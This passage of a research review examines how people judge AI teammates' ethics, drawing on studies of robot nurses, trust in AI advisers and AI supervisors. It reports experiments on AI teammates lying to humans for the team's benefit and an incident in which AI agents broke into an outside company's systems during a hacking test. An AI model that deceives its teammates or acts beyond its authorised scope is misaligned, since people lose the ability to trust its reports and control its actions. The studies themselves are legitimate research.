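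The first study had 1,008 participants in the United Kingdom after exclusions. Each read about either human or AI advisers, some of whom gave utilitarian advice and some of whom did not. In some dilemmas, a person's death was the means of saving others, as when someone pushes a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley. In others, the death was a side effect, as when someone diverts the trolley. People accept the sacrifice more readily when the death is a side effect. Using both kinds helped the researchers distinguish distrust of utilitarian advisers from disagreement with their advice.

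Across the studies, participants expected an AI to make utilitarian decisions. They were more averse to moral advice from an AI than from a human, and particularly averse to utilitarian advice from either. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with the AI in future more often than with a human.

People can therefore expect AI to be utilitarian while preferring that it not be. If a designer mistook this prediction for a request and built a utilitarian adviser, people would probably trust it less. One possible reason, suggested by earlier research that Myers and Everett describe, is that people see someone who would sacrifice one person for the greater good as less committed to those around them and harder to predict. A firefighter could have the same worry about the rescue AI, since an AI that would sacrifice one person to save four might someday sacrifice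 her.

Other experiments on trust found the opposite. In *I Need Your Advice...*, a trolley experiment, people placed more moral trust in human and robot advisers who recommended action than in those who recommended inaction. Myers and Everett also cite a 2019 study of self-driving cars by Young and Monroe, in which people trusted utilitarian decision-makers more than others. In that study, as in Myers and Everett's, people trusted humans more than AI. Young and Monroe used a dilemma in which the death is a side effect, so participants may have trusted the utilitarian agents because they agreed with them. In the trolley experiment, people may have trusted the advisers for recommending action rather than for being utilitarian, because the utilitarian choice in a trolley dilemma is to act.

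### Impressions of teammates and of other AIs

People judge teammates on more than wrongness and blame. In four studies of mixed teams in chess, esports and poetry, an unethical AI seemed more powerful and an ethical human seemed nicer. We can't answer any of the four questions about norms from these impressions. But a team might like an honest colleague much more than a deceitful AI and still think the AI is its strongest member. That could be dangerous, because an agent that seems powerful may keep its influence after people stop approving of it.

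People may also hold one AI's misconduct against other AIs. *The AI Double Standard* tested this in two preregistered experiments. In the first, 720 people read about a chatbot or a human assistant. When the agent acted immorally, participants thought worse of both the agent and its group (chatbots or human assistants in general). This spillover did not differ significantly between chatbots and human assistants.

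The second experiment, with 684 people, used a story that named the agent and described it simply as an AI or a human. An AI's immoral act still lowered participants' opinion of other AIs, but a human's act no longer lowered their opinion of other humans. The researchers suggest that people may see AIs as more alike than they see humans. Because the double standard appeared in only one of the two experiments, it may depend on how a story introduces the agent.

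It is reasonable, to some extent, to judge other AIs by what one AI does. If the rescue AI lies about a slab, every fire service that runs the same software has learned something important about its own system, whereas one firefighter's lie is little evidence about firefighters elsewhere. The inference is much weaker when a different company built the other AI, and people who have only heard that "an AI lied" may not know whether the two systems are related.

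### Perceived mind

Bigman and Gray think that people object to machines making moral decisions partly because machines seem to lack a full mind. They distinguish agency, the capacity to think and plan, from experience, the capacity to feel. In the parole study, participants rated the computer lower than the human committee on both agency (2.73 versus 3.88 out of 5) and experience (1.20 versus 3.70). A statistical analysis suggested that both differences helped explain why people preferred the committee. In the scenario where the child recovered from surgery, only the difference in agency had a significant effect.

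This kind of analysis can't establish that a lack of mind causes the objection. Nearly everyone rated the computer close to the bottom for experience and the humans far above it, so the ratings do little more than distinguish the machine from the humans. Anything else people dislike about machines could produce much the same statistics.

Bigman and Gray tested whether people are more willing to let a machine make decisions when it seems to have more of a mind. One group of participants got a computer that spoke expressively and claimed to have emotions, and another got one that spoke in a flat voice and said it had none. Participants rated the emotional computer higher for experience, or the capacity to feel (1.95 against 1.14), but they were not significantly more willing to let it decide (2.43 against 2.29). Bigman and Gray suspect that a machine with feelings unnerved some participants,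 which could have cancelled out any benefit. The manipulation was also fairly weak, since most participants still doubted that the computer felt much.

In the boating experiments, participants sometimes judged a robot more harshly when it was described as having more of a mind. In one experiment, Sundvall and colleagues described an android as able to think independently and a floating drone as only following its program. Participants judged the android more harshly than the other agents for saving the guilty motorboaters, but did not single out the drone. When the researchers swapped the two descriptions in the next experiment, participants judged both robots more harshly than the human for that choice. A human-like mind and a human-like body may therefore each lead people to hold a robot to a higher standard.

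The two groups of researchers asked different questions, which makes their results easier to reconcile. People may want a decision-maker to have a mind before they let it decide. They may also expect more of a decision-maker that seems able to understand what it is doing. The captain could think the mapping AI is too mindless to choose who waits, and be more forgiving of its bad advice for the same reason. No experiment has tested both parts of this idea together, so it remains a guess.

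### Perceived competence

People might instead prefer human decision-makers because they think machines make more mistakes. Bigman and Gray tested this by stating success rates for the surgery decisions. Only 7% of participants chose the computer when it and the doctor both succeeded 75% of the time, but 72% chose it when its success rate rose to 95%.

That large change depended on asking people to choose between the doctor and the computer. In a second version, each participant read about only one decision-maker and was told that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. A 95% success rate did not significantly raise the score of either the doctor or the computer, and the computer still scored lower (2.49 against 2.94). People apparently give competence a lot of weight when they compare two records directly, but little when they judge one agent alone. Competence also does not easily explain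 the 7% figure, because participants had read that the two were equally good.

Competence seems to matter in other medical decisions too. When people judged decisions about letting a patient die, they preferred a human doctor to an AI. Doubts about the AI's ability accounted for part of this preference, as did doubts about how well anyone could explain its reasoning. A fire service that wants its crews to judge the AI fairly might therefore show them how its record compares with that of experienced captains on the same buildings.

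### Unfamiliarity and social position

People may resist letting computers make moral decisions partly because the idea is unfamiliar. They are more willing if they already know of computers that do similar work, and telling them about such cases can shift their preferences. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, the preference for human decision-makers should shrink as AI systems become common teammates.

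Most of the evidence is too old to show whether exposure to chatbots has removed people's aversion to AI advisers. Bigman and Gray's results date from 2018, and Sundvall and colleagues collected their data between about 2017 and 2021, before most people had used a capable chatbot. Myers and Everett still found the aversion in work published in 2025, which counts against the idea that it has gone. But they asked about trust in an adviser, so their scores can't be compared with the older ones to show a trend. A better test would be to repeat the 2018 questions word for word with people who use AI at work and people who don't.

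None of these explanations accounts well for the missile study by Malle and colleagues, in which people applied the same norm to the pilot and the AI but blamed them differently. *AI in the Sky* suggests that people are less likely to see an artificial agent than a human as part of a social structure, such as a chain of command, so they are less willing to accept the justifications that the structure provides. If a drone said that it had orders, as a pilot could, it might sound like a description of its programming. The participants in these experiments only read about a machine, whereas firefighters who have worked with an AI teammate for months might come to see it as part of the crew and blame it much as they blame each other.

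## Disobeying orders, telling lies and staying within one's role

A good teammate follows the leader's orders and helps the team succeed, but sometimes that means doing something wrong. The captain at the collapsed building could order the AI to have a trapped man sedated after he has refused to leave. The AI could also get the crew moving faster by lying to them. Loyalty to the team conflicts with the man's autonomy in the first case and with honesty in the second. In experiments on such conflicts, people approve more of an AI that refuses the order than of one that obeys it, but they are divided about the lie.

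### An order to medicate an unwilling patient

*Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2022) uses a story set in 2035 about a patient who refuses to take a medicine. The doctor in charge has told the nurse to make sure the patient takes it, because the patient might otherwise be in danger. As far as the nurse knows, the medicine isn't absolutely necessary. The nurse is either a human or an advanced robot, and either forces the patient to take the medicine or disobeys the doctor and leaves the patient alone. Each participant read one version and rated the nurse's decision on ten items, such as whether it was morally right or inhumane. The researchers averaged these ratings into a score from 1 to 7.

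The first of the four experiments had 135 participants, all visitors to a public library in Espoo, Finland. A robot that used force scored about one point lower than a human nurse who did the same. Participants judged the robot and the human equally when they respected the patient's refusal. As in the lifeguard studies, people were harsher on the robot only when it made the worse decision.

The other three experiments each tested a possible explanation for the harsher judgement of the robot.

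| Possible explanation | What the researchers varied | Participants | Robot that used force, compared with a human who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assume that robots are bad at nursing | Colleagues praised the nurse's work or doubted its ability | 981, online | 0.58 points lower if both were competent, 0.68 if both were incompetent |
| People think a robot's use of force does more harm | The next day, the patient was unchanged or died of a sudden illness | 267, in a Helsinki library | 0.56 points lower if the patient lived, 0.70 if the patient died |
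| People react to how much of the chain of command is automated | A human doctor or an AI doctor gave the order | 500, online | Lower whichever doctor gave the order |

None of these explanations accounts for the gap, although competence and outcome did affect the scores. Participants rated either decision lower if the patient died, even though the story didn't connect the death to the nurse's actions. They preferred a competent human nurse to disobey the doctor, but rated an incompetent one 0.35 points higher for obeying. That makes sense if a nurse who keeps making mistakes has little reason to trust her own judgement over the doctor's. The preference did not reverse for robots, although the same reasoning should apply to an incompetent robot. Laakasuo and colleagues say it is unclear why.

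Participants also approved more of disobedience when an AI doctor gave the order. They approved most when the nurse who disobeyed it was a robot, so they evidently did not think one machine has a duty to obey another.

Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people prefer robots that can disobey orders for the sake of principles such as personal autonomy. However, in every version of the story, the same act both disobeyed the doctor and respected the patient. Participants may have cared only about the patient and tolerated the disobedience. To test this, an experiment could describe a robot nurse that uses force on a patient after the doctor orders it to leave the patient alone. If people condemned that robot just as strongly as one that used force on the doctor's orders, they would be objecting to the force regardless of the orders.

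Disobedience in the story also carried fairly little risk, since the nurse had reason to think the patient could do without the medicine. Laakasuo and colleagues describe an earlier study by Vanderelst and Willems, in which people's views of a care robot depended on how ill the patient was and on whether the robot used force or just repeated its request. People might therefore want the nurse to obey if the patient would die without the drug. The nurse's refusal also didn't endanger anyone else. If an AI ignored an evacuation order because a trapped man begged the crew to stay, it would risk the firefighters' lives as well as his. We can't tell from the nursing experiments what people would think of that.

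Before the experiments, an anthropologist read the version with the forceful robot to 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97. Most reacted with aversion or fear, mainly because the patient had lost control over the decision. Some became so absorbed in this loss of control that they forgot the nurse was a robot. When the anthropologist asked about a human nurse, some residents thought a human would be worse, because she would know what she was doing. Many others thought a human would be better, because the patient could ask for her reasons and she could check the order with the doctor.

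Part of the objection to the robot, then, was that nobody could argue with it. This part may be weaker now, because the interviews took place in 2017 and 2018, when few of the residents had probably used a machine that could discuss a decision with them.

### Misleading a teammate for the team's benefit

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 online participants to imagine a search for victims in a building after an earthquake. One group (49 people) imagined misleading a human teammate. Another (50) judged a robot that misled its human teammate, and the last (48) imagined misleading a robot. All three groups considered the same deceptions, each of which would help the team when there was little time or bandwidth to talk:

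- falsely reporting that an area is clear, so that the teammate searches somewhere else
- saying that a door is blocked, because this explains a roundabout route more quickly than listing all the rubble that really is in the way
- secretly blocking the teammate's path, so that the teammate has to unlock a door that the deceiver needs to get through

Participants split into two camps over the false report, in much the same way in all three groups. They were more accepting of the lie about the door, especially when it was told to a robot. About 60% approved of lying to the robot, and about 60% approved of blocking a robot's path. Those who imagined blocking a human's path were ambivalent.

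Approval of the last two deceptions generally fell when participants learned that the teammate would find out, though less so when the teammate was a robot. Since the deceptions were the same either way, participants may have been thinking about how the teammate would feel, or about how hard it would be to work together afterwards.

Across all the scenarios, participants judged a robot that misled a human much as they judged themselves for doing the same. This suggests that people hold AI teammates and humans to a similar standard of honesty. But one group judged its own imagined conduct while the other judged someone else's, so if people are lenient with themselves, the comparison could hide a real difference in how they judge humans and robots. Chakraborti and Kambhampati also report no statistical tests, and with about 50 people per group, a gap of ten percentage points on one question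 could easily be chance.

The scenario may also have made the false report look safer than it would be. If the deceiver is injured before reaching the area, the rest of the team will think someone has already searched it, and a victim could die there.

Participants were much more comfortable with a true explanation that wasn't the real reason. In one version, the deceiver justifies a route by correctly saying that the left and right blocks don't connect on the upper part of the map, although the route wasn't chosen for that reason. Only 15% of those with a human teammate objected. Support was about ten percentage points higher when a robot gave the explanation to a human. An AI that did this would mislead people about its reasoning even though what it said about the building was true, so people who want to check how it reached a decision should worry more than these participants did.

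An AI could tell such lies without malice. Chakraborti and Kambhampati had earlier built a method for a robot to explain a plan by correcting its teammate's picture of the situation until the plan makes sense. Normally, every correction must be true as far as the robot knows. If a designer removes that requirement and asks for the shortest explanation, the program may produce a false one, such as the blocked door, just because it is shorter.

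Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare these lies to those that doctors once told patients for their own good, and cite the philosopher Sissela Bok's idea that deception does cumulative harm because it erodes the trust it depends on. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 70% of the slabs in a building are sound, and that an honest AI correctly classifies 95% of sound slabs and 95% of unsafe ones. When it reports that a slab is sound, there is only about a 2% chance that the slab is unsafe. If the AI instead reports half of all unsafe slabs as sound to keep the rescue moving, that chance rises to about 18%. A captain who knew this would have to doubt every reassuring report, even though most would still be true.

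### Why an explanation helps after disobedience but not after a lie

In Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues' experiment with 156 participants, explanations raised trust in an AI that disobeyed but lowered trust in one that lied. The care-home residents' comments suggest that an explanation might help after disobedience because the team can see that the AI has refused, but not why. It might have misheard the order, developed a fault or noticed a danger. If it says that it stopped a drone because someone was lying in the drone's path, the captain learns that it understood her and was still trying to help, and she can check whether someone was there.

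Explaining a lie can do damage, because the explanation may reveal a deception the team hadn't noticed or remove any doubt that it was deliberate. The team also has less reason to believe the explanation, since the AI has just shown that it will say false things when they seem useful. Even a sincere explanation can make matters worse if the team believes it. If the AI says "I told you the slab was sound because you would have refused to go in", the crew learns that it will probably lie again whenever they are reluctant. In Kox and colleagues' explosion study, explaining a deliberate choice similarly lowered ratings of the partner's benevolence.

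An experimenter could separate these reasons by telling every participant about the lie before giving any explanation. Some participants would then hear the explanation from an engineer who had read the system's logs, and others would hear it from the AI itself. If the engineer's version restored trust and the AI's did not, the AI's lack of credibility would be the main problem. If both versions lowered trust, people would be reacting to the reason for the lie. The lie and the refusal would also have to do equal harm.

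### A teammate that is still growing up

People may change the standard they apply to an agent as it gains experience, or when it has a different position in the team. Lopez, Textor and colleagues (2023), in *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming*, interviewed 14 US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates. The pilots saw themselves as something like parents to a machine that was still developing. They would feel responsible for what it did, and its unethical actions might not lower their trust in it. Once they thought the machine had matured, the same actions probably would lower it.

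This resembles how people treat a trainee. If a new firefighter reveals a victim's medical details on the radio, the captain may blame herself for not training him. She would think much less of a ten-year veteran who did it. But parents and captains can shape the people in their charge, while a pilot may have no influence over software that a company trained elsewhere. Pilots who feel like parents could take responsibility for faults that only the manufacturer can correct.

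It is also unclear what would make a machine mature. Pilots might go by its flight hours, its test results or how long they have known it, but a software update could make all of these out of date. Leniency towards a young system is reasonable only if the system is improving and someone is watching it closely. The pilots seem to accept the first condition, since they said they would expect the machine, after a violation, to show that it was improving or planned to. They also wanted to understand its processing, but worried that they wouldn't be able to.

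The pilots were predicting their reactions to machines they might work with. An experiment could describe an agent as either newly deployed or long proven, then have it commit the same violation in either case. If the pilots predicted correctly, trust should fall further when the agent is described as proven. But it could also fall less, since people who have seen years of good conduct may dismiss one bad act as an exception.

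### Rank and blame

Rank is another way of telling people how much to expect of a teammate. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, Gall and Stanton (2024) had 31 adults guide aircraft past enemy fire in a simple air-traffic game. Each participant had a two-star rank and worked in turn with six artificial teammates. Three looked human and three looked like machines, and each set had a one-star, a two-star and a three-star agent. All six gave recommendations with the same error rates. After each mission, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much their teammate was to blame for the team's errors and problems.

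Participants blamed the three-star human-like agent 0.62 points more than the one-star version, and 0.92 points more when the mission was hard. Rank did not significantly affect how much they blamed the machine-like agents. One participant who blamed a teammate explained, "Expected more from 3-star agents." Another excused a low-ranking agent as the least experienced and most in need of training, a view similar to the pilots' view of an immature machine.

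Participants also accepted more advice from one-star agents than from three-star ones, whether the agents were human-like or machine-like. Gall and Stanton had predicted that people would trust human-like agents more if they had a higher rank. They treat accepting advice as trust, though it measures reliance. Perhaps people take advice more readily from an assistant than from a superior because taking it doesn't feel like obeying. A statistical problem could also have exaggerated the result. The 8,195 decisions came from only 31 people, but ordinary logistic regression, the method Gall and Stanton name, treats the decisions as independent.

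It is also unclear whether rank had any effect at all. Gall and Stanton asked participants to rate each teammate from 1 (follower) to 7 (leader). The averages for all six agents fell between 3.75 and 3.95, so the researchers urge caution about every finding on rank. Participants may have paid little attention to the stars, or they may have expected more of a three-star agent without seeing it as a leader, since all six did the same job. The comment about three-star agents supports the second explanation, but only for the participant who wrote it.

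Even if the effect of rank on blame is real, it concerns mistakes in a game. None of the agents lied, disobeyed or treated anyone unfairly, so the experiment can't show that people hold a high-ranking AI to a stricter ethical standard.

### Norms that depend on the relationship

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) gives a general account of why roles matter, based on four functions that a relationship can serve. Care means meeting someone's needs without expecting repayment, and transaction means exchanging benefits fairly. Hierarchy means coordinating people who have unequal authority, and mating covers sexual partnership. Each kind of relationship requires some of these functions and rules out others. For example, people expect a parent to feed a hungry child for free, but they don't expect a restaurant owner to feed a customer who can't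 pay.

In American samples, norms of this kind predicted people's moral judgements about human relationships better than kinship, closeness or interdependence did. To find out whether people apply the same norms to AI, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, surveyed 432 US adults about seven relationships, including those between fellow workers and between a supervisor and an assistant.

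The rescue offers a test of the account. A firefighter's heart rate and breathing suggest that she is exhausted, and the AI takes her off the next shift inside the building without asking anyone. The account suggests that people will judge this act differently depending on the AI's role, even though the act and its consequences are the same.

| Role of the AI | Norms that apply | Likely judgement |
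|---|---|---|
| Assistant | It serves the crew and has no authority over them | It overstepped, and should have warned the captain |
| Peer | Colleagues look out for each other, but neither commands the other | Its concern was welcome, but it should have urged her to rest and left the decision to her or the captain |
| Supervisor | It has authority over shifts and a duty to protect the people under it | It acted properly, and would have failed her by letting her go in |

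The account works well here because it explains how people could disagree about the AI's act while agreeing about the danger and how tired she was. It also shows why the word "teammate" is too vague. A firefighter who thinks of the AI as an assistant will disagree with a manufacturer who built it as a supervisor about what it should have done.

The role of peer fits an AI least well. Firefighters who cover a tired colleague's shift can expect the favour back, but an AI never gets tired and has no shift for them to cover. Earp and colleagues argue that fair exchange no longer works in the usual way when one side can't benefit from it. A crew may therefore give an AI peer less say over shifts than its members give one another.

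There is also a company behind the AI, an arrangement Earp and colleagues call a layered relationship. If the manufacturer has fixed a heart-rate limit that the captain can't change, the manufacturer is partly supervising her crew, even if everyone calls the AI an assistant.

The account is less informative about lying because none of the four functions is about honesty. Earp and colleagues mention truthfulness, along with politeness, as a general norm that does not depend on a role. A supervisor's authority to rest the firefighter would not by itself entitle the AI to hide its reason and falsely tell her that the shift is full. People might still tolerate more secrecy from a superior than from a peer, but testing this would require a separate experiment.

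Earp and colleagues stress that they are describing what people expect, not what is right. A crew might accept an AI supervisor's decision about shifts even if the fire service had good reasons never to give an AI that authority. Expectations also vary between cultures because what counts as respect for a superior differs.

Expectations also vary between individuals, even when the role stays the same. *Exploring Learners' Expectations and Engagement When Collaborating with Constructively Controversial Peer Agents* (Tanprasert, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people reacted badly to an AI that contradicted them, partly because they expect an assistant to help rather than oppose. In the paper's own experiment, 144 undergraduates prepared debate arguments with AI peers designed to disagree with them. Students who valued control liked an agent that would stop objecting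 when asked, while those who valued a challenge preferred one that followed rules for constructive disagreement. A captain who values control might therefore find an AI insubordinate for repeating a warning that a captain who values a challenge would want to hear again.

### Staying within authorised scope

An agent's authorised scope is the set of systems, data and actions that the people in charge have allowed it to use. An agent can exceed this scope without disobeying an order, by doing something that nobody asked for or permitted. The robot nurse that left the patient alone disobeyed the doctor but stayed within its scope, which it would have exceeded by rewriting the prescription. Older lists of principles seldom name the duty to stay within scope. The closest principles are human control and the US Defense Department's demand for defined uses, which mostly bind the organisation that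 runs the system. The duty has become more important now that agents can operate other software by themselves. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), by OpenAI, describes how the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company outside the test, during a test of their hacking ability in July 2026. The incident illustrates the problem but does not show what people expect from an AI teammate. To learn that, researchers could compare reactions to an AI that finds survivors with its own heat cameras and one that finds the same survivors just as quickly by breaking into residents' phones.

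## Whether people act on their ethical judgements when an AI advises them

A captain may be appalled that an AI broke into residents' phones to find survivors, and still send her crew to dig where it recommends. Ethicality ratings can't show whether people would follow such advice, so researchers have to give people advice and see what they do with it.

### A capable expert with doubtful morals

Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022), in *Capable but Amoral?*, had 428 online participants play drone operators in an animated simulation. Some were on a rescue team after an explosion at a chemical factory and chose where a drone should deliver gas masks. Others were on an air defence team and chose where to shoot down a terrorist's drone, which could kill people on the ground. Players had 30 seconds to make each choice from three places. In the rescue version, one place might offer an 83%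 chance of saving 34 people and another a 51% chance of saving 87. The riskier choice saves more people on average (about 44 against 28) but is much more likely to save nobody.

Each player made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI. The expert was either an adviser that recommended a place or, for other players, a decider that chose the place unless the player vetoed it. The human and the AI gave equally good advice, and neither recommended a clearly bad option.

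Players reported more performance trust in the AI (5.66 against 5.15, on a scale up to 7) and more moral trust in the human (5.00 against 4.46). On average, about 121 players said that a given moral description, such as "sincere", did not apply to the AI, compared with 45 for the human. The moral trust scores exclude these answers, so the AI's score comes only from people who thought a machine could have such qualities.

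According to the abstract, players accepted the AI's recommendations and decisions more often than the human's, but the detailed results are less clear. In the first two decisions, players overrode the AI 52% and 55% of the time and the human 50% and 49%, and neither difference was significant. In the last two, they overrode the AI significantly less often than the human (39% and 38%, against 46% and 43%). Averaged over all four decisions, they overrode the AI 46% of the time and the human 47%. The significance tests are also puzzling, because the six-point gap in the second decision was far from significant while the five-point gap in the fourth was highly significant. The safer conclusion is that players relied on the AI about as much as on the human, despite having less moral trust in it.

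Trust and reliance did not differ significantly between the version where the expert advised and the version where it decided. But the two versions barely differed. In both, players had to actively reject the expert's choice if they disagreed with it, and were told that they were ultimately responsible. The result is therefore weak evidence about an AI whose decisions nobody can veto.

Players held the AI much less responsible for the harm than the human expert (2.64 against 4.39 out of 7), and held its programmer (3.69) and seller (3.81) partly responsible. They felt equally responsible themselves whether the AI or the human expert advised them, so they didn't seem to be using the AI to escape blame.

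Accepting advice is only weak evidence that the advice changed the person's decision. Tolmeijer and colleagues did not ask players to choose before they heard from the expert, so some who "relied" on the expert may already have wanted the same option.

### Reversing a judgement because a robot disagreed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, recorded people's judgements before and after a robot's advice. Participants in a simulated drone war saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed, and participants then judged again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that a mistake could kill children.

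The robot answered at random. It said it could make mistakes, but participants didn't know it was guessing, and nobody told them which of their answers were right.

| Result | Laboratory experiment (135 people) | Online experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First judgements that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept their judgement when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Reversed their judgement when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
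| Reversed their decision about whether to kill when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final judgements that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed, the online participants ended up doing worse than if they had flipped a coin.

These reversals show overreliance, which means relying on an agent more than its performance justifies. They don't show that participants agreed with the robot's ethics, because both assumed that the missile was for enemies and not civilians. They disagreed only about which symbol had been on the screen, and the robot's answer contained no information about that. If the robot had argued that killing a few civilians was acceptable, a reversal could have shown that it had changed someone's ethical judgement.

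Deferring to the robot was an understandable mistake. The robot disagreed with participants in half of the 12 trials, or about six times. A robot that was right 95% of the time would have disagreed with a typical laboratory participant in about 30% of trials, or three or four times, and the difference is easy to miss. The online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves (3.78 against 2.85 out of 5). In both experiments, those who deferred had been less confident in their first answer than those who didn't.

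Participants' moral views did have some effect. They were less likely to reverse a judgement if they had first identified civilians rather than enemies, which suggests that they were reluctant to kill on the robot's advice. A rescue captain might be similarly reluctant to abandon a room where she thinks she heard a voice. But if she is unsure what she heard and the AI attributes the sound to a water pipe, these results suggest that she may well defer to it.

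### Moral advice from an algorithm modelled on criminals

People can defer to a machine about facts and still want to make their own moral judgements. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) tested this in *Zombies in the Loop?*, using three online vignette studies with 1,593 US residents after exclusions. Participants had to favour either a friend or a stranger, for example when hiring for a job to which the stranger was better suited. An adviser told them either that favouring the friend was ethically acceptable or that it was not. The table shows how many then leaned towards the friend.

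| Adviser | Friend favoured after "unacceptable" | Friend favoured after "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial human | 23% | 43% |
| Algorithm modelled on impartial humans | 20% | 34% |
| Algorithm whose basis is unknown | 21% | 32% |
| Convicted criminal | 28% | 27% |
| Algorithm modelled on convicted criminals | 15% | 36% |

Participants ignored the criminal's advice, but the algorithm's advice influenced them about as much as the impartial human's did, even though they knew the algorithm imitated criminals.

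A more charitable explanation may be that an algorithm modelled on many criminals seems less eccentric than any one of them, much as a survey of prisoners might seem more informative than one prisoner's opinion. Krügel and colleagues also recruited the group advised by the criminal after the group advised by the algorithm, and more of its members were men. The difference between the two advisers remained when the researchers controlled for sex and other characteristics.

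About three-quarters of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, while more than half thought that most other participants would not have. The researchers see a risk of self-deception. But the advice changed the share favouring the friend by at most 21 percentage points, so it could have left most people's decisions unchanged. Participants may have been roughly right about themselves and too cynical about everyone else. However, many people may have shifted slightly on the 100-point scale without noticing, and without crossing the midpoint.

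The algorithms in these vignettes were imaginary, and people may not see advice from a real language model as morally inferior. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* reports that Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice as slightly more moral and trustworthy than advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. These ratings don't show whether people would have acted on the advice.

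In a dissertation with four studies, Wolff found no meaningful difference between AI and human advisers in how much they persuaded people to revise their decisions. How helpful people found the advice predicted whether they changed their minds. This fits the results for the impartial advisers in the friendship dilemma. It also suggests that people who say they are averse to moral advice from an AI, as Myers and Everett's participants did, may still use it once they receive it.

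### Advice to lie for money

In the studies above, nobody gained or lost anything by following the advice. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) used real money. Their 1,817 participants each rolled a die in private and reported the result. Each point reported was worth £0.50, up to £3 for a six, but only one participant in ten received the money. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but a group of honest people should report 3.5 on average, so a higher average shows that some people lied.

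Before reporting, most participants read a short text that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. Other people had written some of the texts, and GPT-J, a small language model, had generated the rest after training on the human examples. The average report was 3.98 without advice, 4.59 after dishonest advice from the AI, and 4.58 after dishonest advice from a human. Honest advice from either source made no significant difference (4.00 and 3.92).

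These averages come from people who knew only that the text was equally likely to have been written by a human or an AI. People who were told that an AI had written it complied no less, averaging 4.61 after dishonest advice. This compares people who knew the author was an AI with people who knew it might be, but if people objected to taking dishonest advice from a machine, certainty should have made at least some difference. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021) reported a similar result from an earlier experiment with the older GPT-2. Dishonest advice raised reports by 18%, while honest advice had no effect, and the dishonest advice still worked when people knew that an AI had written it.

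The advice in Leib and colleagues' experiment may have changed people's moral judgements as well as their behaviour. Among participants who knew the source of the advice, those who read dishonest advice rated inflating the result as more justifiable than those who read honest advice (41 against 28 out of 100). However, participants gave these ratings after reporting their rolls, so some may have been excusing what they had just done. Those who read dishonest advice still rated the appropriateness of inflating the result at only 34 out of 100, so some of them probably lied while thinking it wrong. The rolls were private, so it is impossible to identify who did.

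The stakes were small. Dishonest advice from the AI raised the average report by about 0.6 points, or 30 pence for the few who received the money, and the lie had no identifiable victim. A firefighter who would lie for 30 pence on an AI's advice might still refuse to falsify a safety log.

### Unethical orders from an AI supervisor

In four experiments with 1,701 people in total, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2024) found that employees were less likely to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. The experiments on advice did not find such a difference between humans and machines. Employees followed the AI less partly because they attributed less of a mind to it. Their age and general tendency to comply also mattered.

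Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, found that employees also followed *ethical* advice less when it came from an AI supervisor, apparently because they worried less about what the AI would think of them. They complied more when the AI seemed more human. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that an AI supervisor has less authority in general, whether it asks for something good or bad.

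If so, the AI's role explains much of the conflict with the die-rolling results. A supervisor's power comes partly from the employee's wish for approval, and people may not care much about a machine's approval. An adviser can influence people without that power by supplying a useful fact or an excuse, and people can use an excuse no matter who wrote it. Gall and Stanton's tentative finding that people take more advice from low-ranking agents fits this explanation.

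Incentives probably matter too. In the die-rolling task, people could earn more by following dishonest advice but had to give up money to follow honest advice. They followed only the dishonest advice. They seem to have treated it more as permission to do what some of them already wanted than as an order from an AI. People who gain nothing from an unethical order have less use for permission, so the authority of whoever gives the order may matter more.

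The size of the stakes is a less convincing explanation. People followed AI advice about as readily as human advice, both when a few pence were at stake and when dozens of simulated lives were. But no one could actually have died, so the experiments compare small real stakes with imaginary ones. Uncertainty may matter more. Holbrook's participants deferred to the AI mostly when they were unsure what they had seen, whereas an employee who receives a plainly unethical order may have no such doubt.

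None of these experiments varied role, incentives and uncertainty together, so this account is tentative. If people resisted an AI supervisor's order to lie just as much when the lie earned them a bonus, that would be strong evidence against it.

### Partners and delegates

An AI teammate's role differs somewhat from an adviser's or a supervisor's. In *Bad machines corrupt good morals*, Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) distinguish four roles in which an AI could corrupt people: role model, adviser, partner and delegate. A partner joins in the wrongdoing, and a delegate carries it out for someone else. The researchers expected AI to be most worrying as a partner or delegate, because people could profit from misconduct while still feeling good about themselves.

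The role of partner is closest to that of a teammate. People cheat more when they collaborate with another person than when they are alone, partly because helping a partner feels good and distracts from the harm to others. It is unclear whether people also cheat more with a machine, since they may not think it benefits from anything and might fear that it would report them. Köbis and colleagues found so little research on misconduct in teams of people and machines that they called much of their own discussion speculation.

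There is better evidence on AI delegates. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a 2025 *Nature* study. In its die-rolling experiments, people had a machine report the results for them. About 75% behaved honestly when they had to write explicit rules for the machine, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*. PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI* puts the figure at around 50% when they instructed the machine through examples (supervised learning), and at 12% to 16% when they gave it a general goal.

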